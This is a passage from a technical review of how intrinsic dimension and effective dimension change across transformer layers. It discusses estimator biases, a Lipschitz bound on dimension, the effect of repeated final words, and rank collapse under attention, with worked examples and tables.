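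Intrinsic dimension rises and falls most clearly in the MLP outputs. In the residual stream it changes more smoothly and often in one direction, as one would expect of a running sum. A late MLP may write nearly the same few vectors for every question, yet the sum keeps its earlier variety unless the new updates are large or cancel some of the old ones. A falling curve for MLP outputs therefore shows that the updates become simpler, but not that the whole representation does. Cheng and colleagues measured the residual stream, so the fall they found needs a separate explanation.

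A neighbour-based estimate of intrinsic dimension need not fall when a model selects an answer. If the vectors for 10,000 questions separate into four distant groups, one for each answer letter, and the questions within each group still vary along 20 directions, the estimate stays at about 20 because nearest neighbours come from the same group. The estimate falls only if the differences between questions with the same answer also shrink, and we can't tell from prediction accuracy whether they do.

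On arithmetic questions, the larger Pythia models' accuracy began to rise just after the dimension of the residual stream reached a low point, rather than after a peak. Across models, a lower dimension at the last layer was only weakly associated with accuracy, and the association disappeared when Joshi and colleagues considered only models that beat the baseline. They describe their evidence as correlational.

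### Does the late fall reflect next-token prediction?

Several researchers explain the fall as a narrowing towards the output. In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Mabrok (2026) found a rise and fall in six small GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models and interprets the fall as compression towards the prediction step. The architecture makes this somewhat plausible. In the middle of a decoder, a token's vector helps to predict the next token and also supplies information to later tokens through attention. The second use disappears with depth, since the vector cannot supply information to other tokens after the last attention sublayer. The model can then discard details that only later tokens might need.

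There is also a link between dimension and the uncertainty of the prediction. For Llama, Viswanathan and colleagues compared the dimension of the last-layer token vectors in each passage with that of the logits, the scores from which softmax computes the next-token probabilities. The two were almost perfectly correlated (0.96), as one would expect when one is a linear transformation of the other. The dimension of the logits had a correlation of 0.43 with the average entropy of the predictions. A simple case suggests why. If $D$ tokens are possible and all ways of dividing the probability among them are equally likely, the expected entropy is

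$$\sum_{k=1}^{D} \frac{1}{k} - 1 \;\approx\; \ln D - 0.42,$$

so it rises with $D$. But a correlation of 0.43 accounts for only 18% of the variance, and it concerns differences between passages at one layer. It doesn't show that the same relation produces the fall from layer to layer.

In many models, intrinsic dimension rises again in the final layers. This is a bigger problem for the idea that representations narrow towards the output, because the narrowing should be strongest there.

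| Study | Model | Course after the first peak |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Llama-3, Pythia, Mistral, OPT | Falls, then a smaller peak near the output |
| Cheng and colleagues | OLMo-7B | Falls, then a second peak as high as the first |
| Baroni and colleagues | OLMo-2, Pythia-12B, Qwen2.5 | Falls, then a late peak |
| Valeriani and colleagues | Llama-2-70B | Two further peaks, with a minimum between each pair |

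*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a more extreme case in Mistral-7B, where the dimension grows from 25 at layer 25 to more than 80 in layers 30 to 32. It attributes the growth to preparation for the output, which others use to explain a fall. Next-token prediction could require either, since a model might discard most of its information about a text, then spread the remaining vectors apart to distinguish thousands of possible next words. But an explanation that allows both a rise and a fall predicts little unless it specifies the layers where each should happen.

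### Narrowing or a change in vector lengths?

Vector lengths explain much of the entropy valley, so they might also contribute to the fall in intrinsic dimension. Growth shared by all texts cannot contribute, because TwoNN and GRIDE depend on ratios of distances, which don't change when every vector is multiplied by the same number. A single dominant direction also has little effect on these estimators. If a cloud of 10,000 points varies equally along 20 directions and is then stretched a hundredfold along one of them, the participation ratio drops from 20 to 1.004. But a typical point still has hundreds of others nearby along the stretched direction, and the remaining 19 directions determine which of them is nearest.

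The effect of unequal vector lengths is harder to dismiss. When two vectors are perpendicular, the squared distance between them is the sum of their squared lengths. In a cloud of nearly perpendicular vectors, the shortest vectors are therefore the nearest neighbours of almost all the others, and the distance ratios used in the estimate begin to reflect the spread of lengths. If lengths grow more unequal in late layers, the estimate could change even if the directions stay as varied as before.

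Valeriani and colleagues provide some evidence against this. They took their vectors after the first normalisation in each layer, which largely equalises the lengths of individual token vectors, and still found a steep fall in ESM-2. But they then averaged over tokens, which can make the lengths unequal again. Their main results also come from protein and image models.

For decoders, rescaling every last-token vector to length one at each layer and estimating the dimension again would directly test whether the fall comes from the vectors' directions or their lengths. Rescaling can remove at most one true dimension, so if the curve still falls from, say, 20 to 10, most of the fall must come from the directions. If the fall disappears, unequal lengths caused it. A fall caused by length alone could hardly count as narrowing towards the prediction, because these models normalise the final vector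 before they compute the logits.

If intrinsic dimension still falls after rescaling, researchers would still need to show that the fall is linked to prediction. The narrowing account implies that texts with similar next-token probabilities move closer together after the peak, even if their subjects differ. It also implies that texts with one obvious continuation lose more dimensions than texts of the same length with many plausible ones. A stronger test would be to restore, in a late layer, the differences between texts that had disappeared since the peak. If those differences disappeared because they no longer mattered for the next token, restoring them should hardly change the model's predictions.

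## What intrinsic dimension estimators respond to

The peak and fall of measured intrinsic dimension need an explanation in terms of dimension only if TwoNN and GRIDE track the true dimension. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, argue that they do not. They prove that no layer of a network can raise the true dimension of its data, and conclude that the measured rise must have another cause. The argument works for convolutional image networks but has a gap when the data are last-token vectors from a language model.

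### Why a layer cannot raise the true dimension

A function $f$ is Lipschitz if there is a fixed number $L$ such that

$$\lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert \le L\,\lVert x-y\rVert$$

for all pairs of points. In other words, $f$ never moves two points more than $L$ times as far apart as they were. Doubling is Lipschitz with $L=2$. The square root is not, because it moves 0 and 0.000001 a thousand times farther apart, and closer pairs by even larger factors.

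Linear transformations, the usual activation functions, residual additions and normalisation are Lipschitz, and so is any composition of them. Standard attention is Lipschitz only on bounded inputs. Texts up to a fixed length meet this condition because there are finitely many of them.

The definition of dimension in the proof is the pointwise dimension. If data fill a surface of dimension $d$ evenly, the probability of landing within a small distance $r$ of a point $x$ is proportional to $r^d$. The pointwise dimension is this exponent in the limit of vanishing distance,

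$$d_\mu(x) = \lim_{r\to 0}\frac{\log \mu(B(x,r))}{\log r},$$

where $\mu(B(x,r))$ is the probability of the ball of radius $r$ around $x$. TwoNN and GRIDE both estimate this exponent, and on well-behaved data they approach it as the sample grows.

Now apply a Lipschitz layer and write $y=f(x)$. Everything within $r$ of $x$ lands within $Lr$ of $y$, so the ball around $y$ holds at least as much probability as the ball around $x$. With $\nu$ for the distribution after the layer,

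$$\nu(B(y,Lr)) \ge \mu(B(x,r)) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{\log \nu(B(y,Lr))}{\log (Lr)} \le \frac{\log \mu(B(x,r))}{\log r + \log L}.$$

The inequality reverses because $\log(Lr)$ is negative for small $r$. As $r$ shrinks, $|\log r|$ grows without bound and $\log L$ becomes negligible, which leaves $d_\nu(y)\le d_\mu(x)$. A layer therefore cannot raise the dimension.

Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, found that measured dimension rises and then falls across the layers of image networks. Schulte and Rügamer confirmed the rise in AlexNet, VGG and ResNet models, even within single categories of image. Each stage of these networks computes its output only from the previous stage's output, so by the theorem the true dimension cannot have risen, and TwoNN must be responding to something else.

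One possibility is the constant $L$, which disappears from the proof only in the limit. If 10,000 points are spread evenly over a strip of length 1 and width 0.00001, the typical gap between points along the strip is ten times the strip's width, so TwoNN gives about 1. A linear layer that stretches the width 100,000-fold turns the strip into a square, and TwoNN then gives about 2. The true dimension is 2 in both cases, but the original strip is too narrow for TwoNN to detect the second dimension from 10,000 points.

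A network can also raise the estimate by shrinking its strongest directions. *Prune and distill* (2022), which found a similar rise and fall along the visual cortex of rats, credits Ansuini's group with the conjecture that early layers discard low-level information such as brightness and contrast. If a few such properties dominate the distances between images, suppressing them lets many weaker differences determine which images are neighbours. The estimate would then rise even though the network had only removed information.

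### Does the theorem cover last-token vectors?

Schulte and Rügamer found the same early rise in the last-token vectors of three language models and describe it as a violation of the theorem. But a last-token vector is not a function of the previous layer's last-token vector alone, because attention also brings in the vectors of the earlier tokens. Schulte and Rügamer mention this role of attention when they explain why researchers choose the last token.

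Let $X_\ell$ be the matrix of all token vectors at layer $\ell$ and $x_\ell$ its last row. The layer maps $X_\ell$ to $X_{\ell+1}$, so the theorem applies to the whole matrix. Picking out one row is also a Lipschitz map. Together these facts give

$$\dim(x_\ell) \le \dim(X_\ell) \le \dim(X_0).$$

This sets an upper limit on the dimension of the last-token vectors, but below that limit the dimension can rise as well as fall. Suppose each text has two tokens, the first represented by a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and the second by the constant 0. A layer that adds the first number to the second turns $(u,0)$ into $(u,u)$. The whole state has dimension 1 before and after, while the dimension of the last entry rises from 0 to 1.

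Real decoders behave similarly. If 10,000 different texts all end in the same token, their last-token vectors are identical when they enter the first layer of a model with rotary position encoding. The vectors differ only after attention adds information from the earlier tokens, because any function of the last-token vector alone would give the same output for every text.

An early rise is therefore expected in a model that gathers context into its last token, and the theorem does not rule it out. The theorem has the same gap for the vision transformers in the study, where Schulte and Rügamer measured a single summary token, and for averages over tokens. They also propose that a reliable estimator should never show a rise from layer to layer. This test is reasonable for convolutional networks, but on last-token vectors it could reject even a correct estimator.

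### Zero dimension and the scale of measurement

A second theorem in the paper avoids this gap. Because a vocabulary is finite, the set of possible texts is countable, and each text has one last-token vector per layer. A countable set of points has dimension zero. If a text has probability $c$, every ball around its vector has probability at least $c$, however small its radius $r$, and $\log c/\log r$ goes to zero as $r$ shrinks. The true dimension of last-token vectors is therefore zero at every layer, so estimates of 10 or 20 cannot be measurements of it.

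This conclusion is correct, but we learn little about the curves from it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible texts of 20 tokens. From a sample of 10,000, we can't tell whether the vectors of all those texts form a continuous set or separate points packed closely together. Image files are also finite in number, since each pixel takes one of a limited set of values. Schulte and Rügamer exempt images because the light they record varies continuously, whereas nothing lies between two words. That is a fair point about what the data represent, but it doesn't affect an estimate computed only from 10,000 vectors.

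These estimators were meant to measure dimension at a finite scale, not in the limit of vanishing distance. Facco and colleagues give the example of a molecule of $N$ atoms, which has $3N$ coordinates. With infinitely many snapshots of the moving molecule, a perfect estimator would return $3N$, a number they call "clearly irrelevant for practical purposes". Most of the movements are tiny because the atoms block one another, and Facco and colleagues wanted to count the "soft" directions, in which the molecule can move a good deal. Denti and colleagues likewise present the output of GRIDE as a function of scale.

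Cheng and colleagues are less consistent. They write that intrinsic dimension depends on the scale in almost every real system, but they also define it as the dimension of the set on which the data's probability lies, which is zero for text. The criticism therefore applies to statements about a layer's true number of degrees of freedom, but not to the statement that, among 10,000 texts, the arrangement of neighbours looks higher-dimensional at layer 12 than at layer 25.

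For some uses, only the shape of the intrinsic dimension curve matters. *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), a study of how to distribute a model's capacity over its layers, uses thresholds on a TwoNN curve to separate shallow layers from deeper ones.

### Estimates that are too low or too high

Estimates of intrinsic dimension can be far off even when the data have a well-defined dimension. Schulte and Rügamer drew 5,000 points uniformly from balls of known dimension. TwoNN and a related estimator that uses 20 neighbours both underestimated the dimension, and the error grew quickly as the true dimension rose. Placing a 50-dimensional ball in a higher-dimensional space made little difference to the estimates.

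Boundaries are one reason estimators underestimate intrinsic dimension. In a 50-dimensional ball, 92% of the volume lies within the outermost 5% of the radius, so nearly every point is close to the edge. Part of its neighbourhood then falls outside the data, and the number of neighbours grows more slowly with distance than it would in the interior. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) therefore treats its TwoNN values as lower bounds.

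Noise, by contrast, can raise the estimates. *Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* (2026) tested TwoNN on 500 noisy points from spheres of dimension 1 to 8 in a 32-dimensional space. The estimates were about 2 to 18 times too high, and a circle, whose dimension is 1, came out at 18.7. If the noise scale of 0.05 applies to each coordinate, the noise moves a point by about 0.28, whereas 500 points evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1 are 0.013 apart. The nearest neighbours then depend almost entirely on the noise. The study drew no conclusions from its intrinsic dimension measurements.

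Using more distant neighbours reduces the effect of noise but makes the downward bias worse. When Denti and colleagues tested 10,000 points from cubes of up to ten dimensions, the estimates fell towards 1 as the neighbourhoods grew to cover most of the data. The true dimension of a language model's vectors is unknown, so it is hard to tell which error is larger.

The bias of an estimator depends on curvature, noise and uneven density as well as the true dimension, and all of these may change from layer to layer. The estimated dimension may therefore peak at the wrong layer. If the bias depended only on the true dimension, and higher dimensions always gave higher estimates, the peak would be too flat but at the right layer. Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues (2026), in *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality*, prove that their new estimator converges to the true dimension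 whatever distribution the data come from. This convergence could help with images, but it is of little use for text, where the interesting structure exists only at scales much larger than the gaps between possible texts.

### What changes when the estimate rises

Schulte and Rügamer also looked for properties of the vectors that vary with the estimate. They ran 10,000 WikiText prompts through Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, took the last-token vectors, and applied GRIDE with six neighbourhood sizes, from the first and second neighbours up to the 32nd and 64th.

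The distances to all these neighbours grew with depth. In the early layers, near and far neighbours moved away by similar amounts, so the ratio between their distances came closer to 1 and the estimate rose. In later layers, the far neighbours moved away slightly faster, and the estimate fell a little. GRIDE computes its estimate only from these ratios, so the changes in them describe the curve more than they explain it.

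New variation in many directions would produce this pattern. Suppose a text's two nearest neighbours are at distances 1 and 1.2. The ratio of these distances corresponds to a TwoNN estimate of about 4. Attention then gives every text a new component, perpendicular to the old ones, that raises every squared distance by 3. The distances become 2 and 2.11, and the estimate rises to about 13. It would rise by the same amount if the new component were noise, so a higher estimate alone does not show that the model has added anything meaningful.

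The width of the vectors cannot explain the rise, since it is 4,096 at every layer. Schulte and Rügamer also largely rule out the angles between vectors as an explanation, because the average cosine similarity between prompts stayed near 0.2 across layers in Llama and Mistral and near 0.8 in Pythia. However, a component that all prompts share raises the cosine without affecting any distance. An average over all pairs also reveals little about nearest neighbours, so directions around each point could have changed a good deal while the average stayed flat.

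Vector length matches the neighbour distances much better, as both grow with depth in all three models. This growth is common in decoders. In *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, Heimersheim and Turner (2023) found that vectors in GPT2-XL grow by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, or nearly fivefold in total. They excluded the BOS token, which grows far faster at first. The explanation they prefer is that normalisation gives each sublayer only a rescaled copy of the vector, which makes it hard to compute how much to write to cancel an old component. It is easier to write a larger new component, which makes the old one relatively small.

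Part of the growth comes from the weights themselves. When Heimersheim and Turner fed random normalised vectors to the MLPs of GPT2-XL, the outputs grew with depth between layers 30 and 43 at the same rate as in normal use. In some EleutherAI models, however, the vectors become shorter over part of the network.

Distances grow because the vectors get longer, but if all vectors lengthen by the same factor, the ratios between distances don't change. Length can affect the estimate only if the growth is uneven across texts or directions, and Schulte and Rügamer acknowledge that their length measurements don't show whether it is. In their convolutional networks, vector lengths tend to fall with depth and the estimates still rise, which is another reason to doubt that longer vectors explain the rise.

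To measure how evenly the vectors spread, they computed matrix-based entropy across prompts after subtracting the mean. The entropy rose steeply in the early layers and fell in the later ones, much like the GRIDE curve. The two curves also resembled each other in vision transformers and convolutional networks. This similarity suggests that the estimates mainly reflect how widely variance spreads over linear directions, which increases and then decreases with depth.

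This is plausible for ordinary text, but the resemblance between two curves that each rise and fall once is limited evidence for it. When Lee and colleagues shuffled their controlled sentences, the TwoNN estimate and the principal-component count moved in opposite directions. A neighbour-based estimate is therefore not a reliable substitute for a measure of linear spread, even if the two move together across the layers of many networks.

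The entropy curve looks very different from the compression valley in Pythia and Llama, partly because a matrix of last-token vectors leaves out the first token, whose vector is unusually large. Another reason is that many of the 10,000 prompts end in the same few common tokens, so their last-token vectors become distinct only as attention adds context. The tokens within one text are mostly different words, so their vectors already vary at the input. Entropy can therefore fall within prompts and rise across prompts in the same early layers.

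### How repeated final words change the estimate

Those common endings also have a large effect on intrinsic dimension. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) ran GRIDE on the last-token vectors of eight models, including Qwen3-8B, Llama-3-8B and four sizes of Pythia. They used eleven data sets of 10,000 Wikipedia passages each. Every passage has three full sentences and part of a fourth, which breaks off at a chosen noun. In one set all the passages end in the same noun, in another each ends in a different noun, and the other nine have intermediate numbers of final nouns. The text before the final noun always varies.

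Their argument starts from the observation that vectors of the same word in different contexts tend to lie closer together than vectors of different words. Suppose $N$ passages end in $n$ distinct words, with $m = N/n$ passages for each. Every passage then has $m-1$ others with the same final word, and these are its nearest neighbours. Let $K$ be the rank of the farther of GRIDE's two neighbours and $K/2$ that of the nearer one, so that $K$ is twice the $k$ in the earlier formula. There are three cases:

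- If $K < m$, both neighbours share the passage's final word. The estimate describes how one word's vector varies with context, which the study calls the local regime.
- If $K/2 < m \le K$, the nearer neighbour shares the word but the farther one does not.
- If $K/2 \ge m$, both neighbours end in other words. The estimate describes how different words lie relative to one another, which is the global regime.

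The change begins when $m = K$. Substituting $m = N/n$ gives

$$n_{\text{transition}} = \frac{N}{K}.$$

With $N = 10{,}000$ and $K = 128$, the transition begins at 78 distinct words and ends at 156.

| Distinct nouns | Passages per noun | 64th neighbour | 128th neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 400 | Same noun | Same noun |
| 50 | 200 | Same noun | Same noun |
| 100 | 100 | Same noun | Different noun |
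| 250 | 40 | Different noun | Different noun |
| 2,500 | 4 | Different noun | Different noun |

The formula, which has no adjustable parameters, predicted the transition in all eight models for $K$ from 16 to 512. When Osman and colleagues plotted the estimate against $K/m$, the curves for all six neighbourhood sizes nearly coincided and rose as $K/m$ passed 1. The result was the same with another estimator, and also with a data set that mixed nouns with verbs, adjectives and other words.

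The effect of vocabulary size reverses at the transition. In the local regime, sets with fewer distinct nouns have higher estimates, perhaps because each word's cloud contains more points. In the global regime, more nouns give higher estimates, up to a limit. With 2,500 nouns, at least 99.4% of the neighbours at $K = 512$ already end in a different word, and doubling the number of nouns hardly changes the curve.

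This can make comparisons between kinds of text misleading. In 10,000 ordinary samples of each class from Qwen3-8B, nouns had a clearly higher intrinsic dimension than prepositions at nearly every layer. But the samples contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions, an average of fewer than 4 samples per noun and more than 230 per preposition. At $K = 128$, the noun estimate was therefore based on distances between different words, while the preposition estimate mostly used distances between occurrences of the same word. When each class had 25 words with 400 samples per word, prepositions had the higher intrinsic dimension.

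The matched comparison suggests that a preposition's vector varies more with context than a noun's. The first result could still be correct, because nouns as a class may well spread over more directions than a few dozen prepositions do.

Osman and colleagues found the peak in the middle layers in both regimes, so differences in final words cannot be its only source. In the local regime, a passage and its neighbours end in the same word, so the variation between them must come from the preceding text.

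Vocabulary also can't easily explain why shuffling removes the peak, because the shuffled collections of Cheng and colleagues keep the original word frequencies. But their ordinary texts do mix the two regimes. Cheng and colleagues mostly used $k = 16$ to 128, or $K = 32$ to 256. A word that makes up 5% of the text ends about 500 of 10,000 sequences, so all $K$ neighbours of one of these sequences can end in that word, while the neighbours of a sequence ending in a rare word nearly all end in other words.

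The mixture can shift with depth even when $k$ stays fixed. In early and middle layers, almost all of a passage's nearest neighbours share its final word, when enough such passages exist. In the last layers, the share falls to between 0.2 and 0.4 in the most varied sets. Data sets near the transition then move from the local to the global regime, which adds a sharp second peak near the output. Osman and colleagues regard this peak as an artefact. The late peaks in ordinary text might partly have the same cause. Repeating the measurement on texts that all end in the same word could test this.

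The fall after the main peak is harder to dismiss in this way, because the estimate should rise as neighbours with the same final word are replaced by others.

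## What attention does to dimension without training

Attention could lower effective dimension even in an untrained network. For each token, an attention head computes a weighted average of vectors, and different averages of the same vectors tend to be more alike than the vectors themselves. Over many layers, this could pull the vectors of all the tokens in a text towards a single direction, which researchers call rank collapse. This account applies to measurements within a prompt. It doesn't explain the late fall in last-token curves, because averaging within each text gives little reason to expect the vectors of different texts to converge.

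### Pure attention and the doubly exponential bound

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, studied networks that consist only of attention layers, without residual connections or MLPs. They measured how far the token vectors are from being identical. Let $\mathbf{1}$ be a column of ones and $x$ the single vector that best fits all the rows of $X$. The deviation is then

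$$R(X) = X - \mathbf{1}x^\top .$$

For a network with $L$ layers and $H$ heads per layer, they proved that

$$\lVert R(X_L)\rVert \;\le\; \left(\frac{4\beta H}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)^{\frac{3^L-1}{2}} \lVert R(X_0)\rVert^{3^L}.$$

Here $d_k$ is the width of the query and key vectors, and $\beta$ is an upper limit on the size of the weights in each head. The size of a matrix is the geometric mean of its largest row sum and largest column sum, using the absolute values of the entries.

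The power $3^L$ appears because each layer roughly cubes the deviation. Suppose the tokens differ by a small amount $\varepsilon$. The differences between their attention patterns come from products of two deviations, one in the query and one in the key, so they are of size $\varepsilon^2$. Each token's output is a weighted average of vectors that differ only by $\varepsilon$, so differences of size $\varepsilon^2$ in the weights produce differences of size $\varepsilon^3$ in the outputs. With constants of 1, a deviation of 0.1 becomes 0.001 after one layer, $10^{-9}$ after two and $10^{-27}$ after three, whereas ordinary exponential decay would divide it by the same factor at each layer.

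The bound guarantees collapse only if the tokens start close enough together. With $c = 4\beta H/\sqrt{d_k}$, each layer at most cubes the quantity $\sqrt{c}\,\lVert R\rVert$, so the bound shrinks with depth only if this quantity starts below 1. Collapse is therefore not guaranteed for large weights or very different tokens, although Dong and colleagues observed it well outside the guaranteed range.

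Their proof also needs every token to attend to every other, as in BERT. Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*, extended the result to decoders and to models that attend only to nearby tokens. They needed just one token that all the others can reach, directly or through intermediate tokens. In a decoder this is the first token. The deviation after $t$ layers is then at most

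$$C\,(1-\varepsilon^{r})^{t/r},$$

where $C$ is a constant, $\varepsilon$ is now the smallest attention weight that the mask allows, and $r$ is the number of steps from the central token to the farthest one. This is ordinary exponential decay. For example, if the second token of a text gives half its attention to itself and half to the first token, the difference between the two halves at every layer. A narrow attention window makes $r$ larger and slows the collapse. In a 128-token text where each token sees only itself and the token before it, $r$ is 127.

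### Three tokens with a residual connection

Real transformers also have residual connections, and a small example shows how much these change. Take three perpendicular tokens of length one, and let each give weight 0.5 to itself and 0.25 to each of the others. Value matrices are the identity, and the weights stay the same at every layer:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.25&0.25\\0.25&0.5&0.25\\0.25&0.25&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad X_{t+1}=X_t+AX_t .$$

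Averaging leaves the mean of the three vectors unchanged, so adding the result to the stream doubles the mean. Averaging also shrinks the differences between tokens to a quarter of their size, so the same addition multiplies those differences by 1.25. After $t$ layers the squared singular values are $4^t$, $1.5625^t$ and $1.5625^t$.

| Layers | Exact rank | Cosine between tokens | Participation ratio, uncentred | Participation ratio, centred | Uncentred, without residual connection |
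|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.34 | 2.43 | 2 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.65 | 1.63 | 2 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.84 | 1.24 | 2 | 1.00 |

With the residual connection, the differences between tokens nearly double over three layers, but the mean grows eightfold and dominates the uncentred count. Centring removes the mean and restores the full two dimensions that three centred points can have. Something else must also lower BERT's dimension, because it falls in Hadfield's measurement even after centring.

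The centred participation ratio stays at 2 only because the attention pattern is symmetric. Suppose averaging reduced one of the two differences to a half instead of a quarter. With the residual connection, that difference would grow by a factor of 1.5 per layer and the other by 1.25, and after twelve layers the ratio would be 1.03. Attention can therefore concentrate even the differences between tokens along one direction if many layers favour the same direction. This is less likely in most trained models because each layer has its own weights.

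Dong and colleagues tested the role of residual connections in BERT, XLNet and ALBERT, a BERT variant that reuses the same weights in every layer. On 32 biographical excerpts of 128 tokens, removing the connections made the token vectors converge rapidly, both before and after training. The complete networks did not collapse. The test is harsh for trained models because removing the connections gives their MLPs inputs unlike any they received in training.

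They explain the protection by expanding the network into paths. At each layer a path either goes through one head or skips the layer, so there are $\binom{L}{l}H^l$ paths through exactly $l$ heads. In a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 paths pass through a single head, and one path leaves the input unchanged. These short paths do little or no averaging across tokens. In small transformers trained on toy tasks, single-head paths alone memorised label sequences with accuracy above 0.8 and sorted letters with accuracy above 0.6, while long paths did little better than guessing.

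### Exact rank and effective dimension

Cirrincione (2026), in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, makes the stronger claim that for almost every $X$ of less than full rank, adding the attention output to $X$ raises its rank. If so, residual connections would generically prevent rank collapse without the MLPs.

The phrase "almost every" in the theorem allows exceptions that together have zero volume. Matrices of less than full rank have zero volume among all matrices, so the theorem as stated could fail for every relevant input. One important exception is an input whose tokens are all identical. Any average of them is the same vector, and adding it to each token leaves them identical. An MLP can't separate them either, since it applies the same function to each.

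The same method of proof supports the more useful statement that, with typical weights, almost every full-rank input keeps its full rank after attention and the residual addition. But this still concerns exact rank, which stays at 3 throughout the example while the uncentred participation ratio falls to 1.24.

Trained models show the same contrast. Wu and colleagues ran 3,000 Wikipedia excerpts through BERT, GPT-2, ALBERT and T5. The token matrices kept full rank at every layer, with the smallest singular value well above zero, but the average absolute cosine between tokens rose with depth. A proof that exact rank is preserved is therefore not evidence against entropy falling with depth.

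### How large each attention update is

How fast the shared part grows depends on the size of each update relative to the residual stream. Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022), in *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, worked this out for networks with random weights. They multiplied the output of attention by a factor $\alpha$ before adding it, and made two simplifications: every token attends equally to all tokens, and the MLPs are linear. For $n$ perpendicular tokens of equal length, their formulas give an average correlation after $L$ layers of

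$$\rho = \frac{g-1}{g-1+n}, \qquad g=(1+\alpha^2)^L .$$

The correlation is the expected inner product between two tokens divided by their expected squared length, so it behaves like a cosine. With $\alpha = 1$, the growth factor $g$ doubles at every layer, and the correlation approaches 1 as layers are added. With $\alpha = 1/\sqrt{L}$, $g$ stays below 2.72 at any depth.

Most current decoders do not use this scaling, but they normalise the input to each sublayer, which has a similar effect. The residual stream grows while the updates stay roughly the same size, so each update changes the stream proportionally less than the one before. *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts* (2023) describes this as an implicit reduction in the weight of the updates. This reduction does not happen when normalisation follows the residual addition, as in the original BERT, and attention-only networks with that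 arrangement collapse at large depth.

The table applies the formula to 100 tokens and 12 layers. In the middle row, the vectors start with a squared length of 1 and each MLP adds about 1, so the result is a rough estimate.

| Design, with random weights | Growth factor $g$ | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Unscaled updates | 4,096 | 0.98 |
| Normalisation before each sublayer | about 13 | about 0.11 |
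| Updates scaled by $1/\sqrt{12}$ | 2.61 | 0.016 |

An untrained decoder with normalisation before each sublayer should therefore lose dimension slowly. In this simplified model, attention also adds the same vector to every token, so centring removes its effect entirely. Dropout can also prevent collapse, according to *Transformers Get Stable* (2024). Dropout sets random entries to zero during training, which presumably keeps the tokens apart because different tokens lose different entries.

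### Can normalisation itself prevent collapse?

Dong and colleagues had concluded that LayerNorm plays no role, because multiplying a matrix by another on the right cannot raise its rank. But their formula treats LayerNorm as rescaling columns, when it actually rescales each token's row. Wu and colleagues showed that this row rescaling can matter, depending on the weights. The tokens can still converge exponentially if every value matrix is a pure rotation or reflection.

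Their counterexample has two tokens in two dimensions. The first attends only to itself, the second attends equally to both, and the value matrix sends $(x, y)$ to $(x,\, wx+y)$ with $w>1$. If $w=2$, the first token can settle at $(0,1)$ and the second at $(-0.5,\,-0.87)$, almost the opposite direction. Averaging the two tokens halves the second token's vector and moves it up by half a unit. The value matrix then uses the vector's horizontal component to move it down by the same amount, leaving the second token's old vector at half its length. LayerNorm restores the length, so the same cancellation works at the next layer.

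In a decoder without residual connections or MLPs, suitable weights allow stable arrangements of tokens at every rank from one to full. Wu and colleagues built these weights by hand, and in their simulations only a fairly small range of starting positions led to a given arrangement. Attention therefore need not make tokens alike, but the theorem doesn't show that training finds such weights.

### Tokens that gather in clusters

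Collapse need not be uniform. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, treat tokens as particles that move on a sphere, with layer number as time:

$$\dot{x}_i = P_{x_i}^{\perp}\left(\frac{1}{Z_i}\sum_{j} e^{\beta\langle x_i,x_j\rangle}\,x_j\right).$$

The sum is the attention average, $Z_i$ normalizes the weights to sum to one, and $\beta$ sets how strongly attention is weighted toward tokens whose vectors point in similar directions. The projection $P_{x_i}^{\perp}$ removes the part of the average along $x_i$, so the token's vector changes direction without changing length. The query, key and value matrices are all the identity, and there is no MLP.

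Each token moves towards the others, fastest towards those already nearby. In simulations the tokens quickly form a few clusters, which then merge over a much longer time until only one remains. Effective dimension would fall with the number of clusters, dropping early, levelling off for a while, then dropping again. For example, five equally large clusters at right angles to one another would give an uncentred participation ratio of 5, and each merger would lower it further.

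The attraction depends on the value matrix. If the value matrix were the negative of the identity, every token would turn away from the average. With identity matrices, the interaction energy, a total that is larger the closer the tokens are to one another, rises steadily, so the model cannot reproduce the recovery at the end of a compression valley.

Geshkovski and colleagues plot the inner products between tokens in a trained model, ALBERT XLarge, for one Wikipedia paragraph. More and more pairs approach an inner product of 1 over the model's 24 layers, and the trend continues when it is run for 48. ALBERT is a favourable case for the theory because it uses the same weights in every layer, which resembles the theory's repeated step.

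### Trained weights against random weights

*Part 1: Do Metastable Token Clusters Exist in Trained Transformers?*, a 2026 blog post, is a broader test that covers BERT, ALBERT and the GPT-2 family on eight texts of up to 512 tokens, with a run of repeated full stops as a control. One measure is the share of token pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9.

| Model | Trained weights | Random weights |
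|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-base, at its normal 12 layers | about 0 | 1.0 from about layer 3 |
| ALBERT-base, run for longer | rises to about 1.0 | 1.0 |
| ALBERT-XLarge, up to 48 layers | below 0.30 | not tested |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.87 to 0.97 | not tested |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.01 to 0.16 | about 0.75 |

In the two models also tested with random weights, the random weights aligned the tokens far more than the trained weights did. ALBERT-base kept its tokens apart for as many layers as it had in training, and they collapsed together only when it was run for more layers. The interaction energy generally rose from layer to layer in the random models, but it fell in some layers of every trained model, so something in those layers pushes tokens apart. The post concludes that the architecture drives tokens together and that training produces weights that counteract this.

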